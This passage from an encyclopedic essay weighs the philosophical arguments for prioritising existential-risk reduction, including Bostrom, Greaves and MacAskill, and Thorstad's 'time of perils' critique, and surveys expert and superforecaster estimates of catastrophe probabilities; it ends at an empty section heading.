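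Discounting future well-being does more damage to the argument. In 2003 Bostrom thought the argument could survive some discounting, but Greaves and MacAskill write that even a modest rate would defeat it. They are right if the rate is constant, because the weight of a distant life then shrinks exponentially, while a civilisation that can spread no faster than light cannot grow exponentially forever. Greaves and MacAskill reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting well-being merely because it comes later. Economists are less united. In one survey of experts on discounting, 38 per cent agreed with a zero rate.

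### Speed or safety

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could sustain 10¹⁰ people, humanity loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives for every second it delays settling them. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would apparently do best to speed up technological progress.

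Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should give reducing existential risk priority over settling space sooner. People today could change the date of settlement by years or decades, but galaxies last for billions of years. If the future would otherwise last a billion years at a steady level, a delay of 10 million years would remove 1 per cent of its value. Lowering the chance of that future by one percentage point would reduce its expected value by the same amount. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of up to 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Bostrom coined "astronomical waste" for the value lost through delay, but later writers often use it for the loss from extinction.

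Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should aim above all to minimise existential risk. In 2013 he proposed maxipok, a more cautious rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He accepted that there are other moral goals.

### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill generalize this reasoning into a claim about value. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future begins perhaps a century from now. The decisions they mean are how to spend money that isn't restricted to one cause, and which career to choose.

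They use bednets as their benchmark, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They compare this with the expected benefit of spending $100 to lower the risk of catastrophe, using three estimates of the expected number of future lives. They consider 10²⁴ a reasonable minimum, and use the two lower estimates to test whether the argument depends on speculative scenarios.

| Use of $100 | Benefit if 10²⁴ lives | If 10¹⁸ lives | If 10¹⁴ lives |
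|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, only the work on AI does better than bednets, and its figure has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They call both assumptions conservative but acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists. Their conclusion therefore depends either on a real chance of space settlement or digital minds, or on trust in a judgement about what AI research can achieve. It also requires that reducing risk now would preserve most of the long future, though later catastrophes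 could still cut that future short.

Greaves and MacAskill worry more about the tiny probabilities. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one. Always preferring the gamble seems fanatical. Yet anyone who avoids fanaticism must at some point refuse a slightly less likely prize no matter how much larger it is, which also seems wrong. They also argue that society doesn't face such extreme odds, since they estimate that $1 billion would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. They admit that this is less reassuring for a single donor, whose $10,000 might lower the risk by only one in ten billion.

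Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people ought to act on these values, even if morality involves more than producing the best results. In their view, when a great deal is at stake, the sacrifice is small and no one has to violate a serious moral prohibition, people ought to choose an option close to the best. They do not think the far future justifies atrocities. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the general principle that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant. Other philosophers deny that tiny benefits to huge numbers of people can add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer that voting, or fighting in a just war, may be a duty although one person's contribution barely changes anyone else's prospects. But they concede that in those cases nobody gives up the chance to save many identified people, as a donor might by moving money away from a hospital. Karri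 Heikkinen argues that they have not shown the philosophers who deny such a duty to be mistaken.

### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but nobody is worse off for never having been conceived, so the 10¹⁶ future lives would not count toward the loss. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction over the best near-term work may depend on controversial views about the value of creating people.

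Person-affecting views fit common beliefs about having children. Most people think a couple does nothing wrong by choosing not to have a happy child, but would do wrong to conceive one whose life would be nothing but pain. This asymmetry is hard to explain, because if a child who never exists doesn't miss out on a happy life, it isn't spared a miserable one either.

If the asymmetry is applied strictly to the whole future, it implies that survival would be bad. If 1 per cent of 10¹⁶ future lives would be miserable, those 10¹⁴ lives count against survival, and the happy lives don't count in its favour. A defender can reply that happy lives offset miserable ones even though they give us no reason to create people for their own sake. The defender must then explain how something with no positive value can outweigh something bad.

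Extinction is still a disaster on these views. The EA Forum post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that it would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, based on the post's population figure. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of six billion people, a loss comparable with world poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that someone with a person-affecting view should regard existential risk as very important but not overriding. He added that some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. If so, they have far more to lose from extinction, but they also have a reason to hurry, because they would die if settlement came too late. Whether present lives alone justify the priority depends on how much it costs to save them.

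Philosophers have also attacked the person-affecting view directly. A large policy affects when people meet and conceive children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. Most of the people who suffer from climate change in 2200 would not have existed if governments had cut emissions sooner, so on a strict person-affecting view the emissions did not make those people worse off. Greaves and MacAskill think this is clearly the wrong result. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Elliott Thornley considers imaginary cases in which one person splits into two. Thornley argues that these cases present such views with a dilemma, and that one of the options forfeits the advantages the views seemed to have.

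The total view also implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Each view has implications that most people find hard to accept, so it would be rash to give either one no weight.

Greaves and MacAskill's best reply doesn't require settling the dispute. A vast population may exist for a very long time whether or not powerful AI falls under a dictator's control or pursues goals of its own, but its members' lives could be much better or worse. Many person-affecting theories allow two such populations to be compared person by person, even when they consist of different individuals, and rank the better-off one higher. Only the narrowest versions, which rule out any comparison between different populations, give no reason to prefer either. The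 reply therefore supports work on totalitarianism and on AI that would rule over us or replace us with other beings who can suffer, but it gives no support to preventing a pandemic or nuclear war that would leave nobody alive.

### Suffering-focused views

Some people give suffering much more weight than happiness. Suppose that 95 per cent of future lives are good and 5 per cent are as bad as the others are good. If suffering and happiness count equally, the average value per life is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If suffering counts twenty times as much, the average is 0.95 − (20 × 0.05) = −0.05. Bostrom's argument relies on the size of the future, but when the average is negative, a larger future has a lower total value.

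Counting animals can make the value of the future negative, even for someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally. According to the EA Forum's *Summary thread* on *Essays on Longtermism*, a chapter co-written by Walter Veit argues that humans kill more animals in a year than the number of humans who have ever lived, and that animals are likely to dominate the value of the future as well. If people took factory farming into space, counting only human lives would leave out most of the harm.

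Caution about risk doesn't clearly favour survival either. Greaves and MacAskill say that risk aversion strengthens their case, because they propose to prevent catastrophes. This is true if extinction is among the worst outcomes. If a future full of torment is far worse, someone who gives extra weight to the worst case might prefer an early end, a possibility that Richard Pettigrew raises in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*

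Bostrom's argument for keeping options open applies here too, since a humanity that survives could still decide, after long and careful thought, that it would be better not to continue. But this helps only if those in power are willing to reflect and care about those who suffer, because a regime that relied on cruelty would not give its victims the choice.

Greaves notes that people who don't regret extinction are still likely to regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. They can compare it with other futures in which humanity survives, without first deciding whether survival is better than extinction. In the example with suffering weighted twenty to one, a regime that raised the share of bad lives from 5 to 50 per cent would lower the average from −0.05 to −9.5, which on this view is far more harm than extinction could do.

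### Reasons that do not depend on adding up welfare

The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, thinks of humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the hope for a more just society, the search for knowledge, the arts, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. Adams believes we owe this project some loyalty, and that even visitors from another planet would owe it respect if they understood it. An existential catastrophe would end the project or leave little room for it to develop, which would be bad whether or not unborn people lose anything.

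Bostrom also suggests that we may have duties to past generations. They built up an inheritance over thousands of years, and we could be its custodians, with a duty to hand it on. Such a duty would give us a reason not to lose that inheritance, although it wouldn't settle how many generations must follow us.

Samuel Scheffler starts instead from the lives of people alive now. He supposes you learn that you will live out your natural life but that everyone else will die soon after you. You would lose no years, yet much of what you do might seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little reason to continue work that would take decades to produce a cure. Scheffler argues that many of our activities matter to us partly because we expect others to carry them on, so what we value depends on people living after us. Greaves cites him among philosophers who think extinction would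 be enormously bad for reasons that do not depend on welfare.

These arguments widen the support for preventing extinction, but none provides a numerical value to compare with the benefits of a bednet. Bostrom accepts that moral theories may differ greatly over how bad an existential catastrophe is and how much priority preventing it deserves. A billion more years of human survival may add little to a duty to our ancestors or to the meaning of a researcher's work. James Lenman has argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, provided it isn't too soon.

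The arguments can also differ on what must survive. Adams holds that continuity with the past is part of what gives the human project its value. On this view, a civilisation of digital minds that kept nothing of human knowledge, art or hopes would not continue the project, although digital minds make up nearly all the lives in Bostrom's largest estimate.

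## Would lowering the risk now secure that future?

The calculations in the last section assume that avoiding a catastrophe this century saves the whole future. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) objects in *High risk, low reward* that people who survive this century will face new dangers in the next. If those dangers are as great as today's, the future we save will probably be short. He concludes that people who believe existential risk is very high will find it harder to argue that reducing it has astronomical value, although most people would expect the reverse.

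### A simple model

Thorstad begins with a model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century brings the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only by surviving it. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

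**V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r**

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only 4v, the value of four centuries of human life. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century plus everything after it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is:

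**f × r × v/r = f × v**

The risk r cancels out, so the gain does not depend on it. If r is 20 per cent and f is one half, the value of the future rises from 0.8 × 5v = 4v to 0.9 × 5v = 4.5v, a gain of half a century's value. Halving a risk of 2 per cent gains the same amount. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but it also shortens the expected future, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

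If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, the gain is smaller when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point adds 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 2 per cent.

In this model, making the present century safer can add at most v, which is still a great deal. Ten billion people living for a century amount to 10¹² years of life, so cutting the century's total risk by 1% of its current level would save 10¹⁰ years in expectation. If bednets can save a year of life for about $100, that cut would be worth $1 trillion. But cutting the risk by a trillionth of its current level would save only one year of life in expectation. Thorstad accepts that work on existential risk may be quite valuable, but he disputes the claim that even a minute reduction outweighs everything else.

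### Changing the assumptions

Later centuries might be worth more than earlier ones. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth adds 0.5v. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, the same cut adds about 60v. These gains are modest because few civilisations facing a 20 per cent risk every century would last long enough to enjoy the growth. If the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, cutting it by a tenth adds 75 million v under cubic growth.

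With a 20 per cent risk, the sum becomes infinite if value grows exponentially for ever at 25 per cent a century, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Thorstad thinks exponential growth cannot last. If income per person rose by 2.1 per cent a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

Making every later century slightly safer as well would add little value. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every century adds five ninths of v, and cutting it by nine tenths adds 45v.

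### The time of perils

Halving this century's risk is worth far more if the risk in later centuries is very low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in this century and 0.01 per cent in every century after it. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.0001, or 10,000v. The future is worth 0.8 × 10,000v = 8,000v today, and halving this century's risk raises that to 0.9 × 10,000v = 9,000v. The gain is 1,000v instead of 0.5v, entirely because the later risk is lower.

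Thorstad calls this assumption the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. How far and how soon the risk falls matters greatly, as his figures for cutting this century's risk by a tenth show. They assume a risk of 20 per cent per century until the danger passes.

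| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent risk of death per day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense to spend almost anything on surviving. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die anyway, so the money would be better spent making the remaining days pleasant.

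If the time of perils hypothesis is true, the value of halving the present risk depends on how high that risk is, unlike in the simple model. With a risk of 2 per cent in this century and 0.01 per cent afterwards, halving the present risk adds 100v, a tenth of the earlier figure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the danger from AI may therefore make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

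### Why would the danger pass?

Pessimists usually blame present danger on powerful new technology. Since technology will probably become even more powerful, they need to explain why the risk won't keep rising.

One explanation is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. Settlement would protect well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at only about one in ten thousand this century, a tiny part of his total. An engineered disease could travel to Mars with the settlers, and a hostile AI able to take over the Earth could probably take over a small colony too. Settlements many light-years apart would be safer, because they might have years of warning, but people will not build them for many millennia. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity has only an 11 per cent chance of surviving one millennium.

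Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Nations might cooperate more closely, for example, and governments might give future generations a formal voice. Thorstad finds that they give little detail about how wisdom would reduce the risk by so much. He observes that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many citizens to protect as one of these countries, and at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. This seems to overlook that unity could also end the wars and arms races that cause some of the danger. But a world government could become a permanent tyranny. The risk would also have to stay low, because a single century at 20 per cent would destroy a fifth of the remaining expected value, and people today cannot make their distant descendants behave responsibly.

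Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic case for this hope. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a society that allocated its resources well would put a growing share into safety. In his model, this can drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis but has two main doubts. First, Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear technology, and safety research can itself create dangerous technology. Second, countries may spend too little on safety because each would prefer the others to pay.

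Many people who work on AI expect AI itself to end the danger. An advanced AI that reliably did what people wanted could defend them against engineered diseases and hostile AI systems, and help them spread through space. If it arrived this century, the time of perils would be short, as the argument requires. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in his paper. When Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert asked him about it in the *David Thorstad* episode of their podcast, he said the longest written defence he could find was a forum comment of a paragraph or two, and he didn't want to answer speculation with more speculation.

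Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* lists 18 premises that the argument may need, among them that AI can solve the other existential risks and that animals' lives in the future will not be too bad. It also describes how the argument could fail. AI might speed up biotechnology faster than it improved defences, or make people richer without making them safer. The researchers think it reasonable to give this version of the hypothesis a low probability, and mention figures below 1 per cent. If the 18 premises were independent and each had a probability of 80 per cent, the probability that all of them held would be 1.8 per cent. But Rethink Priorities treats the list as provisional and doesn't claim that every premise is necessary, so multiplying the probabilities may give too low a figure.

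Advocates can reply that the hypothesis doesn't need to be probable. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of being true, with the risk falling to 0.01 per cent after this century, and a 99 per cent chance of being false, with the risk staying at 20 per cent. Halving the present risk then adds 0.01 × 1,000v + 0.99 × 0.5v, or about 10.5v, which is 21 times the gain in the simple model. Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk wouldn't increase the gain. If the risk might always be 20 per cent or always be 0.01 per cent, halving it this century adds exactly 0.5v either way.

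In the interview, Thorstad answers that advocates treat each objection as though it were the only one. Their conclusion can still hold if their estimate loses a few zeros because the time of perils is unlikely, or a few because the future population is small, but it may not hold if all the losses are combined. He also says the evidence is so thin that the whole disagreement depends on what people found plausible before looking at it. He finds it extraordinary to claim that risk will fall by four or five powers of ten and stay there, while the advocates he talks to find it plausible. Neither side has a good way to persuade the other. Still, 1 per cent isn't obviously too high a probability for a claim about technology that nobody has built yet, and anyone who puts it at one in a billion also needs an argument.

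### Mistakes in the mathematics

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad examines how advocates arrive at their large numbers. The first mistake concerns two ways of measuring risk. Period risk is the chance of a catastrophe in one period, such as a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over a longer time. If the risk is r in each of N centuries, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

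Bostrom's estimate that lowering existential risk by 10⁻⁸ is equivalent to saving 100 million people refers to cumulative risk over a billion years, so even that small reduction would require a vast improvement in every century. To have a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving all 10 million centuries, humanity would need a constant risk below about two in a million per century, a hundred thousand times lower than the 20 per cent that many pessimists assume.

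The multiplication is correct. The mistake is to measure the benefit over a billion years but judge how easy the work is by whether people could reduce the risk a little in their own century. Reducing the risk in one century brings a benefit on that scale only if the risk in later centuries is extremely low. Even a later risk of 0.01 per cent per century gives an average future of only about a million years. An average of Bostrom's billion years would require a risk of about one in ten million per century.

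The second mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning every existential risk except the one under study. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes. They assumed that the spending would lower this risk by 1 per cent of its existing level, and that without such a catastrophe 10 billion people would live on Earth at any one time for a million years. Using one of their three estimates of biological risk, they calculated a cost of between $18 and $50 for each year of life saved.

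But biosecurity doesn't protect anyone from nuclear war or hostile AI. When Thorstad includes a total existential risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost of a year of life rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. Even with a total risk of 1 per cent, it is between $1,800 and $5,000, far more than with bednets. With the highest of the three estimates of biological risk and a total risk of 20 per cent, it is between $250 and $1,000.

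These corrections also depend on whether the time of perils hypothesis is true. Suppose the spending protects only this century, but total risk falls to 0.01 per cent per century afterwards. Each catastrophe averted then saves an average of 10,000 further centuries, and the cost returns to between $18 and $50, so someone who accepts the hypothesis can keep the original result. Anyone who rejects it must accept a result close to Thorstad's.

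The third mistake is to treat the number of people a place could support as the number who will live there. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children each, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries the average is too low to maintain the population. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the average settled at 1.66 everywhere, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives instead of 10¹⁶, Bostrom's risk reduction of 10⁻⁸ would save 300 people in expectation.

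It is a bold assumption that today's family sizes will persist for thousands of years. The philosopher Richard Chappell doubts that standard population models will still apply once someone invents artificial wombs. Thorstad replies to such hopes that washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment have not stopped the decline in family size so far. He accepts that digital minds might behave differently, since their makers could program them to multiply. The size of the future population may therefore depend more on digital minds than on human parents.

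Population also matters if humanity does settle space. Christian Tarsney compared $1 million spent on health with $1 million spent on helping humanity survive the next thousand years. He assumed that people would then spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. The second option was better if extinction risk was below about 1.3 per cent per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving to the next star, as Thorstad supposes, the risk must be below about 0.15 per cent per century.

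### Tiny chances of vast value

If the time of perils hypothesis has only a small chance of being true, the case for prioritising existential risk rests on a small chance of an enormous gain. Philosophers call it fanaticism to pursue such gains however small the chance. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $10,000 donation has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If averting it has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a long, safe future, the donation has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing that future.

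Larger groups have a better chance of securing that future. On the same figures, spending $1 billion gives a one-in-ten-million chance. If all the world's governments together cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, they would have a one-in-a-thousand chance, which isn't tiny, since people insure their houses against less likely events.

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion. But the result then depends on whether donors consider their chances individually or as a group, and the rule doesn't specify which they should do. If a million donors each have a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe, each would have to ignore that chance when considering it individually. As a group, they have a one-in-ten-thousand chance, which is above the threshold, so the rule would not exclude their donations.

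Another way is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose that no outcome can score more than 100 and that a future of a trillion good lives scores 50. Someone who uses this scale will not gamble everything on a tiny chance of 10⁵² lives. But they will also prefer a guaranteed trillion lives to a 49 per cent chance of any other future, however good, because 49 per cent of 100 is less than 50. Near the ceiling, even billions of extra lives would add almost nothing to the score.

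Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory faces some such problem. Suppose someone who is certain to save 1,000 people is offered a series of trades, each of which makes the number saved ten times larger and multiplies the chance of success by 0.99. Every trade seems good, but after 2,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. Accepting every trade is reckless. Refusing one means turning down a prize ten times as large to avoid a slight fall in the odds, and the same problem arises however much larger the prize is made. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who denies this can think every trade an improvement and still prefer the original certainty to the final gamble, but then has no clear way to choose among all the options.

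Hayden Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is the least bad of these options. One of his reasons is that people who reject it may have to let their choices depend, absurdly, on distant events they cannot affect. If total value has a ceiling, the worth of saving lives today depends on how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt, because those lives count toward the total and leave less value to be added.

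Thorstad's own objections don't depend on rejecting fanaticism. He told Pierson and Gibert that fanaticism worries him but that he has no alternative theory he likes. The wider debate is in much the same position, which gives donors a reason to prefer arguments that work without astronomical numbers.

### Cluelessness

Even someone willing to act on tiny probabilities needs to know whether an action makes a good future more or less likely. Philosophers call the lack of this knowledge cluelessness. Thorstad imagines a driver who might run over either the future founder of a world government or the founder's chief opponent, and who has no idea whether the government would be good. In a case like this, the two possibilities seem equally likely, so they cancel out and the driver can ignore them.

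Hilary Greaves has pointed out that some cases are harder because we have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Asteroid deflection technology is an example. It could prevent an impact, but Thorstad reports that Ord thinks developing it may be a bad idea. The same technology could send an asteroid towards the Earth, and Ord considers this the greater danger because the technology has military and mining uses.

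High stakes make such cases worse. Suppose a project will either cut this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent or raise it from 20 to 30 per cent, and later risk is 0.01 per cent. If the chance that it helps is 55 per cent, the expected gain is 0.55 × 1,000v − 0.45 × 1,000v = 100v, and if the chance is 45 per cent, the expected loss is 100v. Someone who can't tell whether the chance is 45 or 55 per cent doesn't know whether the project is among the best in the world or among the worst.

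Advocates reply that extinction is a special case because we can identify some of its causes today, and preventing them is good whatever happens afterwards, provided the future is good overall. People who give great weight to suffering deny that it will be. The argument is also more convincing for stopping the release of a deadly virus than for founding a world government. Thorstad adds that if earlier calculations left out three factors that could each change the answer by powers of ten, there are probably others that nobody has noticed.

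A donor could respond by acting on a best guess for every probability, but then a trillion-dollar decision might depend on the difference between two guesses that the evidence can't separate. Using a range of probabilities is more honest, though in the example above the result could be anything from a loss of 100v to a gain of 100v, which leaves the donor without an answer. The donor could also ignore effects too remote to predict, but would then have to give up most of the argument from the size of the future.

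Global health has the same problem. A child saved by a bednet may have descendants for thousands of years, and their effects on later risk are as hard to foresee as those of any research project. Andreas Mogensen has argued that, for this reason, we may be unable to say which of two charities does more good overall, even when one clearly does more for the people it helps today. Donors who prefer bednets because the benefits are certain are therefore relying on the benefits they can see and setting aside the long-run effects.

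## How likely are these catastrophes, and how are the estimates made?

In most of his examples, Thorstad assumes an existential risk of 20 per cent per century, while Greaves and MacAskill assume 0.1 per cent for AI alone. Neither figure comes from counting past cases, because humanity has never died out. Researchers can estimate the risk from natural hazards using how long humanity has survived, but they rely mostly on judgement for new technologies.

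### What long survival shows

Homo sapiens has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be surprising if nature were very dangerous to us. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turn this observation into a limit. If extinction has the same yearly rate μ throughout, the chance of surviving for t years is:

**P(survival) = e^(−μt)**

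If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 per year, our species' chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−14.3), or less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would be e^(−2.3), or about one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. The genus Homo is about 2 million years old, and using its record instead of our species' record lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three rates give extinction risks of about 0.7, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent.

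These are upper limits on the risk from all natural hazards combined, including any that nobody has thought of. They fit other evidence. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and even the highest extinction rate the paper cites for mammals is about two species in a million per year. One estimate puts large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years, which may be more frequent than the limit, but people lived through the worst of the past 2 million years.

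A long past might also be misleading, because only a species that survives long enough to develop science can study its own record. We would see a long history even if our survival had been very lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction were common, the few species to develop science would be those that did so unusually fast, so they would see a short history. In one of their models, a species lasts 1,000 years on average but would need an average of a million years to produce scientists, and the few that succeed take only about 1,000 years. In models of this kind, where science depends on a single chance step, the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two.

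The reply fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because every observer would then look back on a long past, however great the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this fixed timetable implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia.

The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. By the same arithmetic, they would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long even if the risk of extinction were 2.9 per cent a year, or about 95 per cent a century, so the record rules out very little. There is hardly any record for engineered germs and superintelligent AI.

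The limit on natural extinction risk still provides a baseline for human-caused risks. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If he was right and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious limit on natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human activity is probably the greater danger, but concede that this comparison is far more speculative than their limit.

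### The main estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported an informal poll of participants at a conference in Oxford. Ord published his own best guesses in *The Precipice*. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can predict better, recruited experts on the hazards and "superforecasters" for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

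| | Sandberg and Bostrom | Ord | Tournament: superforecasters | Tournament: domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2008 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Question | Extinction before 2100 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
| Method | Median of an informal poll | One author's judgement | Median after team discussion | Median after team discussion |
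| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | – |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Nanotechnology | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) | – | – | – |
| Artificial intelligence | 5% | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Totalitarianism | – | – | – | – |
| All causes | 19% | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |

A dash means the table has no separate figure. The totals need not match the sum of the rows. The superforecasters' separate figures add up to less than half of their 1 per cent total, because the institute asked about the total independently. The tournament's figures for pandemics come from a survey held after the main event, because the institute's funders worried that discussing the subject might spread dangerous information. Several people in the 2008 poll suggested adding a totalitarian world government to the list of hazards.

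Only Ord's column gives estimates for existential catastrophe; the other two are for extinction. Someone who thinks that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and another 5 per cent chance of leaving humanity under a permanent dictatorship would answer 10 per cent to Ord's question and 5 per cent to the other two. The tournament also counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, although a group that small might recover. Its questions cover the period up to 2100, while Ord's run to about 2120.

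The institute also asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of people within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 per cent chance of causing one by 2100, against 2.13 per cent for AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, so quoting only one of the two measures can make either hazard look like the greater threat. *Extinction of the human species* explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every kind of environment and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

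In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he said some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it. He has not replaced his original figures, which were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten, because he thought none of the risks had changed enough to require a new figure.

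He also distinguished changes in the danger from changes in what we know about it. Cuts in emissions reduced the risk from climate change. Climate scientists also narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made the worst outcomes look less likely without making the planet safer. A risk estimate can fall for either reason, so a lower estimate does not prove that anyone has reduced the danger.

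### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who described its findings on biological risks. Participants made their own forecasts and wrote out their reasons, then revised both in teams. The institute paid prizes for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so for questions about dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who predicted this best got the highest scores. It is still unclear how well the ability to predict other people's answers matches the ability to predict the distant future.

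The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 and 1 per cent. The two groups differed most about AI in percentage points, but the largest ratio in the table is for engineered pandemics, where the experts' figure is a hundred times the superforecasters'.

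Participants who gave a high figure for one hazard tended to give high figures for the others. Knowing about viruses doesn't help anyone predict how an advanced AI will behave, so this pattern suggests that participants' answers reflected their general outlook as well as their specialist knowledge.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's mind through debate. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views because the outcome was too distant for them to risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

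In comments under the institute's announcement, some participants gave more ordinary explanations for the failure to agree, describing hurried notes, anonymous teammates and waits of a week or more for a reply. The use of online comment threads may therefore have contributed as much to the disagreement as the arguments themselves.

### Who was right in the short run?

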